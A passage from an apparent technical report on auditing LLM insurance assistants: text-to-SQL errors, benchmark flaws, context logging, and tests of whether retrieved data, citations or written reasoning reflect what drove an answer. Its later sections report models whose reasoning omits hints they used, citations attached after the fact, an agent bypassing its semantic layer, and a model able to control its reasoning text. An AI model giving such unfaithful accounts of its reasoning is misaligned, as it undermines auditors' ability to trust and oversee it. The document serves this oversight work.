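  AND cover = 'flood'
  AND effective_from <= '2026-04-20'
```

The database returns row C-3, and the assistant replies that her policy covers floods. She concludes that it doesn't cover leaks and pays for the repair herself.

An auditor who reruns the query on the preserved data gets row C-3 again, with the same hash. The database's own log has a matching entry, and no permission rule or row limit removed anything. All these checks pass even though the condition `cover = 'flood'` is a mistake, because none of them compares the query with her words.

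The auditor can expose the mistake by removing one condition at a time and rerunning the query. Removing the date condition doesn't change the result, but when the cover condition is removed, the database also returns fire, theft and escape of water. A program can produce this list, but somebody has to read her question to see that escape of water belongs in the answer and fire does not.

### Kinds of mismatch and how they look in a log

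| Mismatch | Example for P-118 | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong table | The query reads applications for cover instead of covers in force | An unexpected table name after FROM |
| Missing predicate | With no date condition, the result includes a cover that starts next month | No such condition, and often extra rows |
| Extra predicate | The query keeps only flood cover when the question was about all water damage | A condition that nothing in the question supports, and often few or no rows |
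| Wrong date range | "Last year" becomes the past twelve months instead of 2025 | The start and end dates |
| Wrong join | Combining covers with claims drops every cover that has no claim | The join condition, and missing or repeated row identifiers |
| Ambiguous wording | "Water damage" could mean floods, leaks or both | One reading, with no sign of another |

The washing machine case fits two of these descriptions. If "water damage" plainly includes leaks, the model wrongly added a condition. If the customer might have meant only floods, her wording was ambiguous.

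People make the same mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) checked the reference queries that human annotators wrote for two tests of query-writing systems. For six questions about the owner of a post, the annotators used the table of people who edited it. In four other queries, the date range ended at midnight at the start of the last day, which left out nearly all of that day. An auditor could easily miss this in a log because the end date looks right.

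A program can detect some mismatches. *ModularSQL* (2026) describes a detector that flags a query if it fails, returns nothing or returns too many duplicate rows. For one query-writing system, 65 of the 77 flagged queries were wrong. But the detector caught only 36 of 95 errors in which rows appeared the wrong number of times, and it would not have flagged the water damage query, which returned one ordinary row.

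Checking that a query is valid doesn't help much either. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested an agent on 96 questions about crime in Chicago. In each run, the agent got wrong results for four to six questions using queries that had passed validation, mostly because it had read an ambiguous question differently or used different logic.

### How accurate generated queries are

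Researchers usually measure execution accuracy, which counts a model's query as correct if it returns the same results as a reference query. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, pairs its questions with short notes on what terms mean. Spider 2.0, another benchmark, is built from company uses of databases. Its page, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, says the databases often have more than 1,000 columns.

The best systems now do well on both. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) lists the top scores as of 24 September 2026. On BIRD, the leading system scored 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for human experts. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the 547-question version that runs on the Snowflake database, the top score was 96.7%, up from 23.8% when the benchmark came out.

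A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another database. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026), three systems that had scored 63% to 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored 27% to 37% on a company database with nested records. *BIRD-History* (2026) reports that five models trained for the task scored 67% to 69% on BIRD but 19% to 29% on questions that needed more domain knowledge. None of these was a leading system, and stronger ones would probably lose less.

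Tomitsuka and colleagues built a broader test, a simulated food delivery company with 235 tables. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of 210 tasks. Many tasks also involved forecasts or business decisions, so the score doesn't measure query writing alone. One common failure, which an insurer would recognize, came in a task that asked whether discount offers had paid off among members and non-members. Members whose card was declined kept their benefits for seven days and then lost them, although their contract stayed on record for weeks. In 24 failed runs, the model used the contract dates to determine who was a member, and seven of those runs got every other figure right to within a few dollars. A log of such a run would show a sensible table and dates, so only a reader who knew about the seven-day limit would notice the error.

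### Errors in the benchmarks' own answers

These scores depend on reference answers that are often wrong. Jin and Zhu found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%) with public reference queries. They counted ambiguous questions and incorrect background notes as well as faulty SQL.

They then corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while two others dropped nine places. An insurer that picked its query writer from the original ranking might have picked the wrong one.

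The audit used the August 2025 version of Spider's answers, which the maintainers updated that October. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), the maintainers have had to keep updating the scoring because many tasks allow several valid queries with different correct results. The 96.7% is therefore based on a different answer key from the one Jin and Zhu examined.

With cleaner data, models can match people. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained a model on about 2,500 examples that experts had checked and corrected. It scored 93.0% on a version of BIRD Mini-Dev with corrected reference queries, compared with a human score of 92.96%. The human score comes from a different part of BIRD, so the comparison is approximate.

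### Right results for the wrong reason

Comparing results can also mark a wrong query as correct. Zhu and Choi used a tool that searches for data on which two queries return different results. During training, it found such data for an average of 32.8% of the model's queries that had matched the reference result. In one case, the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched only because each of the customer's orders contained a single item.

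That share comes from a model in training, so it isn't an error rate for finished products. But the same thing can happen in an audit. If P-118 had never included escape of water, the query for flood cover would have returned the right answer to the question about water damage. An insurer that reviewed only wrong answers wouldn't find the fault until it affected a customer with both covers.

An auditor can look for such faults by adding invented rows to a copy of the data. Jin and Zhu tested a query for the slowest lap in a race this way. The database stored lap times as text, and in text order "11:00" comes before "2:00". The original lap times were all short enough to sort correctly as text. When Jin and Zhu added a lap of just over eleven minutes, the faulty query gave a different result from the corrected one. For P-118, the auditor could add a cover for burst pipes to the copy and see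 whether the query finds it.

### Choices that the model does not mention

Some questions have no single correct query. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of "the average rental price per day". Suppose one film costs $6 to rent for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $6 / 4 = $1.50. All four models tested used the first method, and only one also gave the second result.

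The study used 204 tests of this kind. Each had one request that specified the first reading, one that specified the second, and one that left the choice open. Even when a model could compute both readings, it returned both for the open request only 15% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. When a model left a reading out, it could compute that reading correctly on direct request in 72% to 94% of cases. Better SQL skills would therefore not necessarily fix the problem, since these models mostly had the skill but failed to mention the choice.

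This behaviour is hard to see in benchmarks because they usually accept only one reading of a question. Xu and colleagues found 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings that gave different answers. Accepting either reading raised the four models' accuracy on those questions from 25% to 57%. A low score on such questions therefore partly reflects disagreement with the answer writers about what the question meant.

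A query log shows the choice of average only as a formula. An auditor can work out which average the model computed, but not whether the user wanted that one or knew there was another.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it gives an auditor | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Log the question beside the query | The user's words, to compare with the predicates | No flexibility, but the log holds more personal data |
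| Record the chosen reading and the rejected ones | The model's stated interpretation | Some speed |
| Fixed query templates | A short list of queries to check in advance | Questions that nobody anticipated |
| Shared business definitions | One dated meaning for each term | Terms and joins that nobody has defined |
| Confirmation by the user | The user's own account of what she meant | Speed, and use without a person present |
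| Independent regeneration | A second query to compare with the first | Little flexibility, but at least one more model call |

The log should at least include the question, and the fuller P-118 record already does this by linking each query to the customer's message. The insurer needs to keep her exact words, since a rewritten version may already contain the mistake. It should also keep the earlier messages. If she had begun with "My washing machine leaked", the meaning of "water damage" would be clear.

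Recording how the system interpreted the question goes further. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous requests, offers a useful model. It pairs each ambiguous phrase with the SQL fragment that defines it, such as "elderly people" with `age > 80`. The log could hold a similar entry for the water damage question.

```
"interpretation": {
  "phrase": "water damage",
  "chosen": "cover = 'flood'",
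  "rejected": ["cover IN ('flood', 'escape of water')"],
  "shown_to_user": false
}
```

A program can check that the chosen condition appears in the query, but not that the list of rejected readings is complete, because the model supplies the list and may not have noticed the ambiguity. In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) found that the ten models they tested treated about half of ambiguous questions as answerable without clarification. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that the question was clear.

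Xu and colleagues got better results with software that first checks whether a request is ambiguous, then answers each interpretation in a separate model call. The share of ambiguous requests with every interpretation answered was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than with a single answer. The replies are longer, and the log contains one query for each interpretation.

#### Templates and shared definitions

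With fixed templates, a developer writes the queries in advance and the model only chooses one and fills in the values. A template that lists every cover on a policy would have returned escape of water. Experts can check twenty templates before launch, but not queries that the model writes later. The model can still choose the wrong template, and it has none for an unexpected question such as "Which of my covers cost more than last year?" Lacasse and colleagues made MOSS less strict by also letting the model write its own SQL.

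A shared set of business definitions, often called a semantic layer, allows more variety. The insurer's staff would record once that "water damage" means flood and escape of water, how to tell whether a cover is in force, and which tables to combine. They could put these definitions in the model's instructions or build them into software that turns the model's request into SQL.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, asked three models 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a four-kilobyte document of definitions in the instructions. With the definitions, accuracy rose from between 45.5% and 50.5% to about 68% for all three models, which left nearly a third of the answers wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, but each model answered the same questions under both conditions, so the size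 of the gain is hard to dismiss.

When software enforces the definitions, the system also fails differently. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compared the two approaches for dbt Labs, another vendor. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev's account of the results, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 84.1% on a set of insurance questions when it wrote SQL freely and 100% through the semantic layer. Failures with free SQL were wrong numbers stated confidently, while failures with the layer were usually refusals, which are much easier to find in a log.

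However, the layer cannot express every query. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* notes that 3 of its 11 questions needed more joins than the layer allowed until staff prepared extra tables. Agents may also bypass the layer. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes an agent whose semantic layer can follow only one join. The agent typically sends the layer several requests, reads the SQL it returns and writes the final query itself. An auditor should therefore check whether the layer produced the final query or only supplied parts of it.

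The model still has to interpret the question when terms have approved definitions. If the layer defined "flood" but not "water damage", the model might use "flood" as the nearest match for a question about water damage. *GROUND* (2026), a system that enforces approved definitions, found that recognising an undefined term still depended on the model. A wrong definition affects every answer that uses it, so the log should record the version of each definition.

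#### Asking the user or a second model

The assistant could have asked, "Do you mean a flood, a leak or both?" Sullutrone and colleagues found that clarifying questions work well when models ask them. After a simulated user supplied the missing information, the models' SQL accuracy was on average within three points of what it was when they had the intended meaning from the start.

Asking the customer to approve the SQL would be much less useful. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites earlier user studies showing that people struggle to find and repair errors in generated queries. Plain-language explanations help somewhat. In the experiments in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), they helped people more with spotting errors than with repairing them, and they helped non-experts most.

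Frequent questions also annoy people, and an agent working overnight has nobody to ask. In a simulated conversation, Xu and colleagues' method of answering every reading of a request needed 35 to 41 fewer user replies per 100 requests than asking first. When the user picked a reading, adding that choice to the original request worked better than rewriting the request. Adding the choice also keeps the user's original words in the log.

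In independent regeneration, a second model receives the question and writes its own query without seeing the first. The software runs both and reports any difference in the results. This can catch a careless mistake, such as a missing date condition, but is less effective against a misreading that most models share. In the rental example, four models from two companies all chose the same average, so comparing their results would have shown no difference. Agreement between two queries is therefore only weak evidence that either matches what the user meant, although it is good evidence against a random slip.

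For the insurer, a template that returns every cover on a policy would suit most questions about P-118, and shared definitions would suit the rest. The assistant should also say in its answer how it interpreted the question, for example "I checked only for flood cover." That short sentence would probably have led the customer to ask about leaks.

### The part that needs a reader

A program can rerun the query with each predicate removed in turn, list the rows that predicate excluded, and check which definitions applied. Someone still has to read the customer's words and decide whether those rows belonged in the answer. A stored field can't settle this, because it would itself be someone's interpretation of those words.

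A model can do some of this reading but should not do all of it. Zhu and Choi used a reviewer based on o3, an older model, to look for errors in BIRD's questions, notes and queries. The reviewer was right about 90.6% of the errors it reported, but it found only 24.5% of the errors that experts eventually identified. The experts' work needed checking too, since 16.2% of their first corrections failed a second expert's review. Readers of ordinary transcripts also make unsupported claims, as the tests with missing citation bindings showed.

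The exact log leaves the reader much less to check. In the washing machine case, the reader needs the conversation, the condition `cover = 'flood'` and the three rows it excluded to judge whether "water damage" could have included escape of water. Across thousands of conversations, the program can send the reader only the cases where removing a condition from the query adds rows for the same customer. This filter would miss a query that read the wrong table, so the reader should also see a random sample of the other conversations.

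## Checking whether the answer used the returned data

Even when a query matches the customer's question and returns the right rows, the model may never receive them or may answer from something else. In the P-118 case, the query record shows that the application received rows C-1 and C-2 on 3 March. An auditor has to follow row C-2 through several more steps to connect it with the word "theft" in the answer.

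### From the returned rows to the context

| Step | What can happen to row C-2 | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A reranker drops it as less relevant | Every candidate, with its score and the reason for dropping it |
| Summary | A model shortens both rows to "standard cover" | The text before and after, and the model call that shortened it |
| Assembly | The software cuts it to fit a length limit | The limit, the order of the parts, and what the software cut |
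| Sending | The provider shortens the request | The exact request, and the provider's count of input tokens |
| Answer | The model names theft, with or without citing C-2 | The full output, with bindings for any citation labels |

Suppose the insurer limits each request to 8,000 tokens. The instructions take 1,200, the conversation 2,600 and the booklet passages 4,175, which leaves 25 tokens for the cover rows. Each row takes about 20, so the software includes the fire row and cuts the theft row. The query log would still list both rows, and their hash would still match, because the log records what the software fetched. An auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model had received the theft row.

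Summaries can lose details in a similar way. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, that condensing stored information can delete the exact identifier or date that a later step needs.

The most important thing to save is therefore the exact context, copied after trimming and just before the request leaves the insurer's software. Rebuilding it later from the template and the rows is risky, because a developer may have changed the code that combines them. Even a copy of the request can be incomplete, because some providers let an application refer to an earlier conversation by an identifier instead of sending the text again. The application then has to save that text separately. The provider's token count is a useful check. If the insurer's copy has 8,000 tokens and the provider counted 6,100, the model probably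 received less than the log contains.

The log should also record which row each part of the context came from. The word "theft" may also appear in a booklet passage, so finding it in the context doesn't prove that row C-2 was included.

### Facts that arrive without a retrieval

If the log shows no retrieval of a fact, the model may still have had it. For the flood cover on P-118, it could have come from:

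- the customer, perhaps in other words, such as "the river policy I added on Sunday";
- a memory that the assistant saved in an earlier conversation;
- another tool, such as a search of the customer's emails;
- other data that implies it, such as a bill with a surcharge for living in a flood zone;
- the model's training.

All but the last leave some text in the context, but a search for the word "flood" would miss the first, so someone has to read for meaning. Memories need their own log entries, with the date and source of each item. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months ago can override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher.

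### Tests for trained-in knowledge

Dates can sometimes show, without a test, that a model did not learn a fact in training. The insurer recorded theft cover on P-118 on 1 February 2026, so a model whose training ended in 2025 must have guessed it or learned it some other way.

Otherwise, the auditor can ask the question without any retrieved data, several times and in several wordings. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, did this before they tested an agent that searches a network of linked records. The model alone answered 5 of 30 questions correctly, so they left those five out of later experiments.

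If the model answers correctly without the record, it did not need the record to answer. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it did, because a model may hold a fact but fail to recall it when the question is worded a certain way. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes small models that recovered such facts when researchers copied in part of the internal state from another request. In one model, recall reached 96.3% when the copied state came from a request about the same fact and 95.1% when it came from a request about a different one. The small difference suggests that the model already held the fact.

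In a substitution test, the auditor changes the fact in the context and sees which version the model gives. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a paper on storing documents inside models, counts an answer that matches the altered value as coming from the context and one that matches the original as prior knowledge. For P-118, the auditor could change "theft" to "subsidence" in the saved context. If nothing else there mentions theft and the model still answers "fire and theft", it is probably drawing on its training.

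When a test alters the retrieved text, it should change only the fact and keep the wording natural. *MemoReason* (2026) criticizes earlier tests that regenerated whole passages, because the new sentence structure or the new position of the evidence could also explain a different answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, and notes that a clumsy substitution can signal that the text is implausible.

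These tests show what a model can do, which may differ from what it did on 3 March. Asking without retrieval removes the context, and context changes how a model behaves. *Three Regimes* reports a 2024 finding by Cheng and colleagues that in over 60% of cases, six models disregarded answers they had learned when given extra text, even irrelevant text. A substitution test creates a conflict that did not exist at the time. If the record and the training both pointed to theft, the model may have drawn on either or both.

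### Removing a record and rerunning the model

To test influence, the auditor removes one record from the saved context, leaves everything else alone, and has the model answer many times with and without it, since its answers vary from run to run. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the resulting score for a document *d* and a claim *c* as

score(*d*, *c*) = Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

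Here are invented results for P-118.

| Version of the context | Answers naming theft |
|---|---|
| Both rows | 19 of 20 |
| Theft row removed | 2 of 20 |
| A booklet line of the same length removed | 18 of 20 |
| "Theft" changed to "subsidence" | 1 of 20 (17 named subsidence) |

The score for the theft row is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. With only 20 runs of each version, the true difference could plausibly be between about 58 and 93 percentage points, but it is clearly large.

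The third version is a control, since removing any text may change the answer. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) found that deleting the correct answer from the retrieved text lowered a standard accuracy score by 37 to 65 points, while deleting other text of the same length lowered it by at most 13. When Terrenzi and colleagues removed randomly chosen records that their main agent had not cited, its answer still changed in 31% of cases, so a single changed answer is very weak evidence that the system used the removed text.

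These numbers estimate how the model tends to behave with this context, but on 3 March it answered only once. If the rates are accurate, the model names theft in about 95 of every 100 runs with the theft row and about 10 of every 100 without it. At most 10 of the 95 answers would therefore have named theft without the row, so at least 85 of them, or 89%, depended on it. The original answer probably did too, but the log can't confirm this. The estimate also assumes that the insurer can still run the same model with the same settings.

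A record can score near zero even if the model used it. If the fact that the customer's plan includes theft is also in a booklet passage, removing either source alone may change nothing because the other is enough, so the auditor has to remove both. With ten passages and 20 runs per condition, removing one passage at a time takes 220 runs, including 20 with nothing removed. Testing every combination would take 2<sup>10</sup> × 20 = 20,480 runs. A practical compromise is to test single records, then groups that contain the same fact.

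The auditor can remove the row from the saved context to test its effect on that one model call. Deleting the row from a copy of the database and rerunning the whole assistant tests its effect on the full run, during which the assistant may notice that the row is missing and search elsewhere.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this kind of test. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30. An AI agent chose the edits, and a full investigation cost about $1 to $2. The researchers trusted the measured changes but did not treat the agent's written explanations as ground truth. None of the three tools they tried for reading a model's internal activity helped another model predict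 which edits would matter. Making the edit is the better method for an auditor who can rerun the model.

### Citations that support a claim and citations that caused it

A model can cite a source that supports a statement without having relied on that source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the source, and the source both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

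An auditor can check whether a source supports a statement by reading the source or using software. *VeriCite* (2025), for example, uses a trained classifier to decide whether the cited passages imply the statement. Row C-2 supports "P-118 covers theft" regardless of how the model produced those words. Data can also influence a model without supporting its output. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action.

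Wallat and colleagues tested for citations that a model attaches after settling on an answer. They copied a few words of the answer into another passage and ran the model again. Command R+, a 2024 model, cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the 57% figure as if it applied to current systems generally, but the figure comes from one model and a test without a control.

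*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added the control in tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the context.

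| Questions from | Cited sentences that followed the planted words |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% |

Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The control was most useful when the test planted words in passages the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but the original answer had already cited all of them, so these rates don't by themselves show that the planted words caused the citations.

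Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explains the change. Their percentages therefore show how easily a citation moves, but are a less certain measure of how often a model cites a source it didn't use.

Evidence from inside a model supports this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model, on questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. When the researchers strengthened the components involved in citing, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had missed, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed. Citing and answering therefore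 seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model and for questions this simple.

Citations still give some evidence of which records an answer depended on. Terrenzi and colleagues' main agent visited about twelve records per question and cited about two. On the 25 questions that needed retrieval, removing the cited records lowered its accuracy from 76% to 36%, while it scored 84% when the same number of random records were removed. Removing the records it had visited but not cited lowered accuracy to 68%, only two questions below the original 76%, which is much weaker evidence that uncited records mattered. An auditor can reasonably use citations to choose which records to remove first.

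### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues treat this text as model output, not an observation of the computation behind the answer, so it is a declared relation, like a citation.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares such reasoning with the results of a removal test. The researchers had a model forecast events from news articles, then removed one article at a time, making 1,303 removals across 354 questions. They also reran the unchanged prompts as a control. The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between reruns of the unchanged prompt. The researchers averaged only three answers per prompt, so some of the smaller shifts may be due to chance.

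The model disclosed its use of false evidence more often. When the researchers inserted one misleading article, the model adopted the article's claim and cited the article on 81.2% of 489 questions. On another 2.5%, it adopted the claim without mentioning the article. The two tests count different things, but the first shows that an answer's failure to mention a record is poor evidence that the record had no effect.

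In other studies, researchers plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran 12 open-weight models 41,832 times and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

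A log that keeps only the visible reply loses much of this evidence. A keyword search by Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their replies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared reasoning and replies in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer. The two diverged in 55.4% of cases overall, and the rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. The insurer should save the reasoning as well, if its provider supplies it.

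Reasoning can also show that a model saw a record and rejected it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on sources that they tended to dispute. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. When GPT-4o, an older model, departed from a source, its reasoning usually didn't mention it. An auditor could find the rejected record only in reasoning that mentions the rejection.

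#### The case for written reasoning

Hint tests may be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so checking for particular words can mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*<sub>1</sub> the accuracy with it, their measure is

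gain = (*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>0</sub>)

A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the explanation didn't help. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain was 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers, which were also models, to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not actively steer a car away from pedestrians, then chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. Explanations are therefore useful for deciding what to test, but any single one may be badly wrong.

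Auditors cannot yet look up how reliable a given model's reasoning is. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that none of the companies reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. They also note that OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning substantially better than earlier models. Reasoning from a model with this ability is weaker evidence on its own, even if the model never uses the ability to mislead.

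### When it is enough to know what the model received

Many audits need none of these tests, because they only have to establish what information the system supplied to the model. If the customer complains that the assistant gave her an incomplete list of covers, the exact context shows that it received fire and theft but nothing about flood. Her refund does not depend on whether row C-2 caused the word "theft". A privacy audit to establish whether the assistant received another customer's records also needs only the context, regardless of how the model used them. The context is also stronger evidence than the tests provide, because it records what happened on 3 March, while the tests estimate influence from later runs.

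A record of the information an assistant received is not enough to settle a complaint about its reasons. Suppose an insurer's assistant recommends refusing an application after receiving a note about the applicant's depression, and the applicant wants to know whether the note made the difference. If the assistant recommended refusal in 14 of 20 runs with the note and 3 of 20 without it, the note clearly mattered in runs like this one. A result of 14 against 13 would be harder to interpret, because with so few runs the note could still have raised the chance of refusal by 30 percentage points. The insurer would need several hundred runs of each version to rule out a moderate effect. Alternatively, it could keep such notes out of the context, and the saved context would show that it had done so.
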